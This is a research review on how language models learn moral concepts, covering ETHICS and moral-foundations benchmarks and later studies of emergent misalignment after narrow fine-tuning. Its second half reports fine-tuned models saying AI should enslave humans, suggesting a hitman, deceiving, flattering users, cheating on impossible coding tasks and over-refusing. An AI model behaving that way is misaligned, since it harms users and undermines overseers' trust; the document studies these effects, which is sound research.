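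The views also differ on whether a model trained on examples of a single kind of wrongdoing, such as overcharging customers, learns a concept or only a polarity, meaning which side counts as good and which as bad. The size principle favours the narrow concept. On the selection view, the model will adopt whichever of its existing concepts fits most readily, which could be as broad as "bad". If McDowell is right that nobody can master one virtue alone, a rough polarity may be all that such narrow training can teach. Nativists make no clear prediction about machines, but would expect a child to extend the lesson to acts with the same structure of intentions and causes.

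Fairness and harm may or may not have a compact structure, meaning a short description that covers boundary cases as well as clear ones. Nativists and Nichols both need something like this, because they explain fast learning by a small set of principles or simple rules. The selection view does not require one, because a dozen labels could pick out even a very complicated concept if the learner already has it. McDowell denies that anyone could give such a description without relying on moral understanding.

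Another disagreement is whether stated reasons can replace examples. For Nichols, one sentence about a rule's scope could replace many of them. On the selection view, a reason is another hint, and helps only a learner that already has the concept. Nativists should expect reasons to matter most for the exceptions that each culture adds, since people apply principles such as double effect without being able to state them. McDowell thinks a good explanation can lead someone to see a case differently but never provides a rule that settles the next case, so the learner still needs examples.

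## Whether results on ethics datasets rank concepts by difficulty

If some moral concepts are harder to learn than others, models should score lower on them. The ETHICS dataset allows this comparison because it covers several concepts. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with more than 130,000 examples in five tasks. With up to 32 examples of a task in its prompt, GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, scored 15% on justice and 73% on commonsense morality. Most of that difference comes from how the researchers counted correct answers, so it doesn't show that justice is far harder to learn from few examples.

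### What the five tasks ask

Paid online workers wrote most of the cases. For the justice task, some described how one person usually treats another, then gave two reasonable and two unreasonable explanations for a change in that treatment. Others wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable claims about what somebody deserves. The model has to classify each explanation or claim as reasonable or unreasonable.

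The deontology task does the same for duties. If someone asks you to walk their dog, you can reasonably answer that it had a walk half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk theirs. In the virtue task, the model picks which of five character traits a scenario shows. In one scenario, a woman knowingly leaves with too much change from a clerk, much like the customer in the theft example, and the fitting trait is "dishonest". In the utilitarianism task, the model judges which of two experiences is more pleasant, such as biting into a sour apple or into a capsule of laundry detergent. In the commonsense task, a narrator describes doing something, and the model says whether it was clearly wrong. Some stories are a sentence or two long, and others are whole posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

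Other workers then labelled the cases again. For justice, deontology and the short commonsense stories, the researchers kept a case only if at least four of five workers agreed. Virtue labels required agreement from all three judges, and utilitarian rankings from a majority of seven. Reddit posts needed at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test knowledge of widely shared judgments, so they avoided subjects such as mercy killing and assumed ordinary circumstances. So "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

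Keeping only the cases that people agree on makes the labels reliable, but it removes the cases they hesitate over, and it may remove more of them for some concepts than for others. Suppose people disagree about half of all questions about what someone deserves but only a tenth of questions about theft. After filtering, the dataset would contain the easier half of the questions about desert and nearly all of those about theft. The share of cases removed for each concept would then be a better measure of its difficulty than a model's score on the cases that remained.

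### Why the raw scores can't be compared

The table shows GPT-3's scores next to those of ALBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned on each task. ALBERT's training data included about 22,000 justice items and 14,000 commonsense stories.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-3, few examples | ALBERT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3% | 15.2% | 59.9% |
| Deontology | 6.3% | 15.9% | 64.1% |
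| Virtue | 8.2% | 18.2% | 64.1% |
| Utilitarianism | 50% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| Commonsense | 50% | 73.3% | 85.1% |

In the commonsense task, each story counts separately. In the justice and deontology tasks, a model scores only if it gets a whole group of related items right. Someone who guesses on four yes-or-no items will get all four right once in 16 times, or 6.3%. If p is the chance of getting one item right, and the four answers are independent, the score for groups is p⁴. GPT-3's 15.2% on justice then corresponds to about 62% of single items, because 0.62⁴ is about 0.15. Its disadvantage compared with commonsense morality shrinks from 58 percentage points to 11. (The same correction doesn't work for virtue, where only one of the five traits fits. A model that always answered "no" would get 80% of the traits right and never complete a group.)

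Having 22,000 training examples rather than 32 does not by itself make justice as easy to learn as commonsense morality. After the correction, ALBERT scores about 88% on justice, slightly more than its 85.1% on commonsense morality. But BERT-base, an older and weaker model with the same fine-tuning, gets only about 71% of single justice items right, compared with 86.5% on commonsense morality.

Pretraining seems to have mattered too. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have the same architecture, but RoBERTa-large had about ten times as much pretraining data. After the same fine-tuning, its estimated score on single justice items was 87%, compared with 76% for BERT-large. On commonsense morality, the gap was only about two points (90.4% compared with 88.5%), though there was less room to improve. This fits the view that examples select a concept the model already has, because the same labels led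 to higher scores in the model with more pretraining data.

These estimates assume that a model's four answers are independent, which is unlikely when the items are so similar. A model that can't tell them apart may call all four reasonable, which gets two right but scores nothing for the group. If GPT-3 got two items right in every group it failed, it got 58% of the single items right overall. If it got three right in each of those groups, it got 79%, which is better than its commonsense score. Under the same two assumptions, ALBERT got between 80% and 90% on justice, and its commonsense score is in the middle of that range. The published scores therefore don't show which of the two tasks was harder for either model.

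Even with exact scores for single items, comparing scores across tasks would mean comparing answers to different questions. The commonsense task is to judge whether an act was clearly wrong, while the justice task is to judge whether an ordinary person could reasonably offer a certain justification. People often find a justification reasonable without agreeing with it.

### What the harder test shows about shortcuts

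A model can also score well by using superficial cues, such as words that happen to be common in stories about wrongdoing. To reduce this, Hendrycks and colleagues built a second, "hard" test by adversarial filtering. They trained two small models on four-fifths of the examples, had them predict the labels of the rest, and repeated this with five different splits. They put the examples with the largest errors in the hard test.

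BERT-base scored 86.5% on the ordinary commonsense test but 48.7% on the hard one. A simpler model that averages the meanings of the words, ignoring their order, dropped from 62.9% to 44.0%. That is clearly worse than guessing, so the cues that usually helped it must have pointed to the wrong answer on the hard test. BERT-base's answers also changed with details that should make little or no difference. It gave a 55% chance that a narrator was clearly wrong to advise "Lauren" to be sterilised to improve the gene pool, but 46% when her name was "Ruth".

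But the size of the drop exaggerates the role of shortcuts. Compressed versions of BERT and RoBERTa did the filtering, so the hard test consists of examples that models closely related to these two got wrong. BERT-base would have lost points on it even without using shortcuts. GPT-3, which is less closely related to the filtering models, fell only from 73.3% to 66.0%. It had also been given too few examples to learn many of the dataset's quirks. Some of the hard examples may have wrong labels, since the researchers gave the ordinary test an extra round of checks.

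Filtering also changes which concept looks harder. On the hard test, ALBERT's estimated score for single justice items is 79%, but its commonsense score is 59%. The selection method could explain much of this reversal. The researchers selected commonsense stories one at a time, so they could fill the test with the ones the small models got most wrong. They selected justice items in groups, by average error, so each group could include some easy items.

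Neither test includes stories that people disagree about, but the researchers separately collected about 1,000 Reddit posts on which the votes were split almost evenly. A model that had learned the boundary between wrong and acceptable should be less certain about these posts than about ones with a clear verdict. Given one post of each kind, RoBERTa-large was less certain about the contested one 69% of the time, BERT-large 58% and ALBERT 56%, where guessing would give 50%. These models got 85 to 90% of the clear cases right but were poor at telling which cases were close.

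### Which moral concern a text expresses

A second group of studies uses the five categories of moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The model identifies which of these concerns a text expresses. It doesn't have to judge whether anyone acted fairly or loyally, so these studies test only part of what having a moral concept requires.

The most direct few-shot experiment, now mainly of historical interest, is *Towards Few-Shot Identification of Morality Frames using In-Context Learning* (Roy, Nakshatri and Goldwasser, 2022). It gave GPT-J five labelled tweets by US politicians for each moral foundation, then had it sort 100 new tweets, 20 from each category. *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models, including GPT-4, on Reddit comments. It also measured how well a single human annotator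 matched the majority of the others, which gives a human score to compare with the models'.

Both studies report F1, which combines precision P (the share of the labels a model assigns that are correct) and recall R (the share of the relevant texts it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect score is 1. The Reddit figures in the table are for comments about everyday life, and GPT-4 saw no examples.

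| Foundation | GPT-J, tweets | GPT-4, Reddit | Human annotators, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Fairness | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Loyalty | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Sanctity | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Authority | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The two models had trouble with different concepts. GPT-J did best on sanctity and worst on fairness, while GPT-4 did best on care and worst on authority.

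GPT-J's low score on fairness partly reflects which labels it favoured. Its precision and recall imply that it called 44 of the 100 tweets "care" and 35 "loyalty", but only three "fairness". Two of those three were correct, so it missed 18 of the 20 fairness tweets. This doesn't mean that it couldn't recognise fairness at all. In another part of the experiment, Roy and colleagues told the model which foundation a tweet expressed and asked about the people and groups in it, for example who had received unfair treatment and who had cheated. With five examples per role, GPT-J scored 0.75 on fairness, its best result for any foundation, and 0.36 on authority, its worst. (Authority has four roles to tell apart and the others have three, which makes it somewhat harder.)

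### Rarity or disagreement

Human annotators and GPT-4 did worst on the same three foundations in the Reddit data, which looks like evidence that some concepts are unclear even to people. Bulla and colleagues suggest that these categories may be inherently ambiguous.

Rarity could produce the same pattern, because F1 falls when a category is rare even if the annotator is just as good at recognising it. For example, an annotator might find 80% of the comments that express a concern and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. If 300 out of 1,000 comments express it, the annotator makes 240 correct labels and 70 false ones, for an F1 of 0.79. If only 30 do, there are 24 correct labels and 97 false ones, and F1 drops to 0.32. A low human F1 therefore isn't enough to show that people disagree about the concept.

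Authority fits this explanation well. Across everyday and political comments combined, GPT-4 found 67% of the comments that expressed authority and 70% of those that expressed care, but only 19% of its authority labels were correct, compared with 69% of its care labels. In a comparison with the best human annotator for each foundation, every recall figure for authority is a multiple of a quarter, which suggests that the sample contained only four comments that expressed authority. Sanctity seems harder in a way that rarity can't fully explain, because GPT-4 found only 49% of the comments that expressed it.

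Roy and colleagues' test had equal numbers of tweets in each category, and sanctity and authority scored highest. This supports the idea that they scored low on Reddit because they were rare there. The evidence isn't conclusive, since GPT-J was a much weaker model, the tweets came from politicians, and 20 tweets per category is a small sample. Disagreement among annotators probably also affects scores. GPT-4's F1 for care was 0.78 on everyday comments but only 0.55 on comments about US politics, where annotators agreed less often.

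### What a few examples add

A model can score low on a concept without examples and still learn it easily from a few. How much its score rises when it sees examples is better evidence of how hard the concept is to learn from them. Bulla and colleagues tested two smaller models with zero, six and twelve examples. With twelve, Mistral-7B's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.52 on care, from 0.25 to 0.38 on fairness and from 0.17 to 0.22 on sanctity. Mixtral, the larger of the two, improved from 0.55 to 0.64 on care, but hardly changed on fairness, authority or sanctity, and did slightly worse on loyalty.

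Care therefore seems to benefit most from a few examples, but the examples may have taught the models how to do the task more than what care is. Without examples, Mistral rarely assigned the care label and found only 17% of the comments that expressed care. When the researchers instead asked first whether a comment had moral content and then which foundations it expressed, Mistral's score for care rose to 0.55 without examples, slightly higher than its score with twelve.

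*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also found that changing the question had a large effect. Researchers often ask a model about each moral foundation in a separate prompt, but Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about all five at once. On Reddit comments, this raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. They got a similar improvement by asking about one foundation at a time and including the model's earlier answers on the other four in the prompt. Seeing the alternatives apparently helps the model decide what a label covers. Once the prompt listed all the foundations, adding definitions or labelled examples made no significant difference.

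These results fit the selection view fairly well. If GPT-4o-mini already has a concept of sanctity, a list of the neighbouring concepts may be enough to show which one the researchers mean. The results also show that a low score is not a safe sign that the concept itself is difficult, because rewording the prompt removed much of authority's apparent difficulty without any training.

Fine-tuning gives different results. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 50, 300, 3,000 or 30,000 labelled texts from Twitter, news and Reddit, then tested it on other kinds of writing, such as arguments and short moral vignettes. They measured how often the model ranked a text expressing a foundation above one that didn't, a measure that doesn't depend on how rare the foundation is. Training on 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse, especially on loyalty and sanctity. With 3,000 examples it improved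 on care, fairness and authority but still did worse than the untrained model on loyalty and sanctity. Even when the fine-tuned model was trained on 30,000 examples, the untrained model with the better prompt was the best of the tested methods in 12 of 20 comparisons.

This is the best evidence here that particular concepts resist learning from a small set of labels, possibly because people express loyalty and sanctity very differently across settings, and a model trained on tweets learns the vocabulary of tweets. Sanctity might mean disgust at a politician's "sick message" in one text and marital fidelity in another. If so, a more varied set of examples might help more than a larger set of similar ones.

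An unfamiliar category can be easy to classify when the texts are clear. Chen and colleagues also tested liberty, a proposed sixth foundation, using vignettes that psychologists had written to illustrate one foundation each. GPT-4o-mini, which had not been trained on liberty, scored 0.97 and made one mistake.

### Newer models on the same concepts

All these models are now well behind the best. The most recent scores by concept come from the study by Machidon and colleagues, in which newer models still scored several points lower on ETHICS items about justice than on those about commonsense wrongs. The researchers scored items individually, so the gap doesn't come from scoring whole groups. It is a better reason than anything in the original results to think justice is harder.

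The gap is still small, and 500 items spread over several tasks are too few to measure it precisely. If 100 of them were about justice, a score of 85% would have a margin of error of about seven points. The justice items also still require judging whether a justification is reasonable. Some of the remaining difference may come from disagreement among the human judges about justice.

Finding the same order in other datasets would support the ranking only if those datasets were independent. Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, in *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, surveyed 45 datasets and traced most of them to three, including ETHICS. All three rely mainly on Reddit and paid online workers, so new datasets often reflect the same population of judges and repeat the same mistakes. Eight of the 45 specify no moral theory, and nine more do little beyond naming one. "Fairness" scores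 from two datasets may therefore measure different things. Clausen and colleagues recommend measuring how consistent and certain a model's judgments are, which doesn't require deciding which moral theory is correct.

### Whether the verdicts hold under distraction and pressure

A model that changes its answer for irrelevant reasons hasn't reliably learned a moral distinction, even if its first answer was right, so consistency matters when ranking concepts by difficulty. The unrelated anecdotes that Shaw and colleagues placed before moral scenarios also affected how models judged other people's conduct. After an unpleasant anecdote, the small model Gemma-3-4B was 48 percentage points more likely to call an everyday action wrong than with no anecdote. Pictures of unpleasant things, such as garbage, generally had weaker effects than text.

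With long Reddit posts, the distractors still changed verdicts, but not consistently towards disapproval. The moral values that models mentioned in their reasoning stayed much the same, so it is risky to treat a model's stated reasons as evidence that it has the concept. Three of the four model families in the study were small and the fourth was GPT-4.1, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current frontier models.

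In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested how models respond to social pressure. They turned 2,000 ETHICS items into two-option choices and added notes claiming that experts, or nearly everyone, had chosen one of the options. On factual questions, nine models gave up a right answer 32% of the time under the strongest notes, and corrected a wrong one 40% of the time. On the moral items, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell good moral advice from bad.

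But before any pressure, the models' answers to the moral items matched the labels only about half the time. Even GPT-4o scored 48.6%, although the much older GPT-3 had scored 73% on commonsense morality. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, "helpful" and "misleading" notes both push it away from an answer it gave for other reasons, so we should expect it to change its answers equally often in both cases. The figures also imply that even on items where at least seven of the nine models agreed, their answers matched the labels only 51% of the time. This suggests a problem with how the researchers converted the items more than a lack of moral knowledge.

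The experiment is therefore weak evidence about moral judgment, though it does show that models often defer to a claimed authority. Asking them to reason briefly first raised the rate at which they gave up right answers on moral items from 37% to 51%. Neither this study nor Shaw and colleagues' shows whether verdicts about fairness, for example, are less stable than verdicts about honesty, because Kim and Flanigan combined the ETHICS tasks and Shaw and colleagues divided cases by ambiguity.

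### What is left of the ranking

The original order of the ETHICS tasks isn't a reliable ranking of difficulty, because it depends on how the researchers grouped and filtered the items. Recent models still score a few points lower on justice than on commonsense wrongs, but the questions aren't quite comparable. Among the moral foundations, care is plausibly an easy concept, although it came only third in GPT-J's results. The main evidence that loyalty and sanctity are hard is Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, since many of the low F1 scores could be due to the concepts' rarity or the wording of the prompt.

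A case's ambiguity predicts difficulty more consistently than the concept it tests does. In the studies by Shaw and colleagues and by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, verdicts were generally less stable in ambiguous cases. This instability isn't necessarily a mistake, since people disagree about those cases too. But it means that a concept's score depends heavily on how many ambiguous cases its test contains, and ETHICS excludes as many of those as possible.

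To rank concepts by how many examples they need, researchers would have to give the same model none, five and fifty examples of each, with the same kind of question and equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The test cases should lie near the boundary but still have a verdict that judges agree on, such as borrowing a ladder the day after its owner refused to lend it. Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell from the evidence which of the four views is right. The order of difficulty varies between models, as the selection view predicts, but the tests varied too, which alone could have changed the order.

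## Whether narrow training teaches a moral concept or only good versus bad

Benchmarks measure which moral distinctions a model can already apply. Researchers can find out what it learns from new examples by fine-tuning it on one narrow kind of conduct and testing how it behaves in other situations. A model that has learned to overcharge customers might cheat only on prices, treat people unfairly in general, or behave badly in every respect. In the last case, the examples may have taught it only the difference between good and bad.

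### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests of this kind. It also said AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. This broad change after narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

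The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that it was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the original researchers had chosen in advance. It also rises when the requested answer format, such as a Python string, resembles the training data.

Betley and colleagues compared the model with three controls. One was trained on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but in each example the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. None of the three became misaligned in a similar way. The third control is the most informative because it differed only in the code's apparent purpose. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intention the answers seem to reflect affects the model's behavior.

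This may not hold for smaller models. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a model with 14 billion parameters, the copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and the copies trained on the educational version of the code did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. The first training step pushed the model harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no innocent purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets produced.

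### Why the exception is harder to learn

Every training example was about code, so "write insecure code" and "behave badly" fit equally well. A learner that treated the choice of cases as evidence would follow the size principle and, after 6,000 examples, overwhelmingly favour the narrower rule. But fine-tuning of this kind normally trains a model to predict only the answers, so the narrower rule gains no advantage from explaining why every request was about code. Which rule the model learns then depends on its inductive bias. Emergent misalignment is therefore weak evidence against Nichols's account of children, because children may well notice which cases adults choose to comment on.

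Soligo and others studied this bias in 2026 by comparing two solutions to the same training task. With the general solution, the model gives bad answers on every topic, and with the narrow one only on the topic of its training data. To obtain the narrow solution, they added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. The quantity that training reduces then has the form

L = L(training examples) + λ × KL(original model ‖ new model)

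The first term measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far its answers on other topics have moved from the original model's, and is zero if they haven't changed. The weight of this penalty is λ. Suppose the original model answers a question safely 99% of the time and the new one only 70%. If we count only whether each answer is safe, the divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.70) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.30), or about 0.31.

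The penalty worked, so a model can learn the narrow behaviour. But the general solution fitted the training examples better, held up better under small random changes, and had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability.

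A simplified calculation shows why a model trained on bad medical advice may get worse on every topic instead of learning an exception for medicine. Imagine that training can adjust two settings in the model. One makes answers worse on every topic, by 1 point for each unit of adjustment. The other affects only medical answers, by 0.3 points per unit, because so specific a distinction was rarely useful in pretraining. Making medical answers 1 point worse takes 1 unit of the general setting or 3.3 units of the medical one. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each setting in proportion to its effect, so it ends with about 0.92 units of the general setting and 0.28 of the medical one. Answers on all other topics are then 0.92 points worse, although no training example covered them. Training favors the medical setting only when something, such as the KL penalty, discourages changes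 to the general one.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without such a penalty. They trained a model on risky financial advice several times, with different schedules for the size of the training steps. They hoped to find a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The differences were small, and shrank as they asked the models more questions.

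A KL penalty can also make the model learn the training task less well. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured this effect in a related setting, where one model picks up another's traits by training on its outputs. The heaviest penalty cut misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6%, but accuracy on the training task fell by 12.3 percentage points. A penalty that limited only the model's drift towards the unwanted trait cut misaligned answers to about 6.5% with no loss of accuracy, though results varied a lot between runs.

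Where in the network the learning happens matters too. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on other topics such as cooking and do-it-yourself repairs. For each pair of topics, the rates of unsafe answers followed

Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic)

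Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. The slope β measures how quickly bad behaviour on the new topic increases as the model learns the training topic. Common ways of restraining training hardly changed the slope, and reduced the spread of bad behaviour to the new topic mainly by making the model learn less.

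Training only the last three layers of the network did lower the slope. From medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, it was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. Suppose two models give unsafe answers 50% of the time on medicine and 16% on repairs. If further training raises the medical figure to 84% in both, the repairs figure rises to about 26% with the lower slope and 36% with the higher one. Developers can therefore narrow what the model learns without showing it any good behaviour on other topics, but they can't fully confine the effect this way.

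### Training on good conduct

Good behaviour spreads as well. In a 2026 OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. They generated conversations designed to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and fairness, in 12 areas including health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of one model's training mix. They trained a comparison model on the standard mix alone, using the same computing power. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the first model scored 0.607 on average and the comparison model scored 0.406.

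The trained model also improved on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, on topics such as deception, safety and health advice. Thirty of these improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness in the same conversations instead, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked, so the conversations alone can't explain the gains.

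In a stricter test, the 5% came only from conversations about health. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although the health conversations can't have taught it anything about programming. Its score on a test of general misalignment from Betley and colleagues rose from 0.840 to 0.877, but this improvement was not significant.

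The table shows the seven traits the researchers tested directly. The last column shows each gain divided by the difference between the comparison model's score and a perfect score of 1.

| Trait | Comparison model | Trained model | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.532 | 0.764 | 0.232 | 50% |
| Resisting rule by status or dominance | 0.515 | 0.752 | 0.237 | 49% |
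| Protecting the less powerful party | 0.499 | 0.724 | 0.225 | 45% |
| Planning for risks | 0.372 | 0.576 | 0.204 | 32% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | 0.264 | 0.468 | 0.204 | 28% |
| Truthfulness | 0.371 | 0.542 | 0.171 | 27% |
| Openness about its own reasoning | 0.323 | 0.467 | 0.144 | 21% |

Fairness had the highest score before and after training. Its score rose by half of the possible gain, compared with little more than a quarter for truthfulness and corrigibility. The study defines fairness as applying standards that would still look fair if the people involved swapped places. A model can meet that standard by treating everyone alike, without knowing whether merit or need should decide who gets what, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that fairness is hard to learn. Each trait also had its own conversations and scoring criteria, so some tests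 may have been easier. Because the model trained on all 15 traits at once, we can't tell from the table whether learning one trait improves another.

Some of the improvement on the separate evaluations came from refusing more often. Across the alignment evaluations, the trained model refused 23.9% of requests and the comparison model 13.2%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore also compared the two models only on questions both had answered, using 20 evaluations that included the seven trait tests. The trained model did better on 19 of them. Its average gain was 0.20 on the seven trait tests but only 0.06 on the other 13, with almost no gain on some tests of deception and scheming (secretly working against its instructions). So much of what the model learned stayed close to the traits it had trained on, although some of it spread widely.

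### A change of character

When narrow training has broad effects, the model may have learned a general concept, such as harming people. It may also have taken on a different persona, a consistent character that shows in everything it writes, or moved along a single internal direction from good to bad. Nadaf looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's internal activity on those answers therefore came from how it represented the speaker.

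These differences were similar across four unrelated topics. Nadaf summarised each topic's differences in four dimensions of the model's activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the topics' dimensions overlapped by 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. Blocking the dimensions throughout training on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones made no difference. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The model therefore already had the capacity for the bad character before any harmful training, and the training appears to have made use of it. But blocking the dimensions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't separate the bad character from the narrow behaviour.

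The model in this experiment had already been trained as an assistant, which could have given it a picture of a bad assistant as well as a good one. Betley and colleagues provide some evidence that misalignment can emerge without assistant training. They took a model that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned it on insecure code, and it also gave misaligned answers at a high rate. But it answered every question with code, so they had to place their questions inside a programming task, where it is hard to distinguish insecure code from other misbehaviour.

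If the persona explanation is right, a model learns very little from the examples about where a moral concept's boundary lies. It has to distinguish good advice from bad before it can reliably give bad advice. Betley and colleagues quote a training example about extreme sports in which the assistant tells a kayaker heading for whitewater rapids that a helmet and life jacket aren't strictly necessary. To give equally bad advice about another sport, a model has to know what makes that sport dangerous, and it probably learned this in pretraining, not from the bad examples. Similarly, a model that becomes dishonest after learning to overcharge customers may have the same concept of a fair price as before and only use it differently.

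The usual measurements can't detect a shift in the boundary either. In most of these studies, a second model rates each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 and makes sense. This method picks out flagrant cases such as the hitman. To see whether training had changed a model's concept of overcharging, researchers would need pairs of nearly identical sales, one just fair and one just unfair. They would have to ask the model whether each sale is fair, as well as observe what it charges.

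A model can generalise widely from narrow training even when there is no good or bad to learn. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built an artificial language in which every task had two equally acceptable answers. They trained a small model to prefer the first kind of answer everywhere, then trained it to prefer the second kind in one task on one topic. The new preference spread to other topics and, less strongly, to other tasks.

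### Why a single good–bad direction is too simple

If training moved a model along one line from good to bad, every kind of bad behaviour should increase together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this by fine-tuning eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measuring eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). They excluded questions on the topic of the training data and expressed each change as a share of the possible increase:

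Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

In one model, Gemma-4-31B, the average change was 0.425 for deception but at most 0.066 for any other behaviour. The formula exaggerates this difference because deception was already common. The models' deception rates before training ranged from 46 to 70%, so a change of 0.425 amounts to 13 to 23 percentage points, which is still far more than the other behaviours changed.

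Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical overall rates on the eight questions from Betley and colleagues. In half of the pairs, the models differed by at least 0.28 on some behaviour, four times what chance variation in the questions would produce. They usually differed most on deception. The overall rate still accounted for about 60% of the variation in the models' profiles. A polarity could explain this large common part of the behaviours but not the substantial remainder. The researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the remainder may be chance variation between training runs.

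Other results also suggest more than one dimension. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, which would be surprising if they had simply switched from good to bad. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models flattered users about as often on new topics as on the training topic, while unsafe advice usually spread less. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found that a model's rank on one evaluation only weakly predicted its rank on another, with an average correlation of 0.107. One common factor explained 28% of the variation, more than the 15 to 21% expected by chance but much less than a single scale of goodness would produce.

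The spread also depends on what the user asks the model to do. Askin and colleagues wrote harmful answers for four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) on three topics (medicine, finance and sport). Models trained on one combination carried the harm over to new topics more readily than to new tasks. Training on bad tutoring led to bad advice, for example, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. The difference may arise partly because some tasks, such as summarising a mathematical passage, leave little room for harm. But a model whose character had changed completely should still do harm where it can, so the result suggests that the models had partly learned a habit tied to the task.

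Good examples restored good behaviour more evenly across tasks than bad examples corrupted it. Training a misaligned model on good answers from almost any one of the 12 combinations brought its rate of misaligned answers close to zero on a broad set of questions. A symmetrical polarity doesn't explain this difference. Possibly the models' original training had already taught them to behave well on all of these tasks, so a few good examples were enough.

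Training on good conduct may also limit how far a narrow bad behavior spreads to a model's general behavior. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had gone through the reinforcement learning on beneficial traits and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Both learned to give bad advice, and their scores on a health benchmark fell by 0.31 and 0.35. On a test of general misalignment, however, the first model's score fell by only 0.08, while the second's fell by 0.36. If a single good-versus-bad setting controlled both medical advice and general behavior, the general scores should also have fallen by similar amounts. But the second model had missed the standard reinforcement learning too, so the training on beneficial traits may not have caused the difference.

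### The same examples in a prompt

Early experiments found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning but not from examples in the prompt. Later experiments found that prompt examples could also cause it, in some models and under some conditions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Google's Gemini eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 questions, many of them on other subjects. They presented the harmful answers either as examples of how the assistant responds or as documents to consult. The documents led to misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, and the examples did so about 30 percentage points more often. When the researchers removed every question close to money, physical risk, medicine or crime, the financial examples still led to misaligned answers 28.6% of the time.

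Both conditions gave Gemini the same harmful text, so the difference came from how it interpreted the text's purpose. When the researchers asked it to continue in the style of the documents, misaligned answers rose from zero to 68%. This helps explain why fine-tuning spreads misbehaviour more reliably than prompting does. A prompt can present a bad answer as something to imitate, assess or avoid, whereas fine-tuning trains the model to produce it. Even in fine-tuning, the surrounding request can change what the model learns, as it did when GPT-4o was trained on insecure code that users had asked for.

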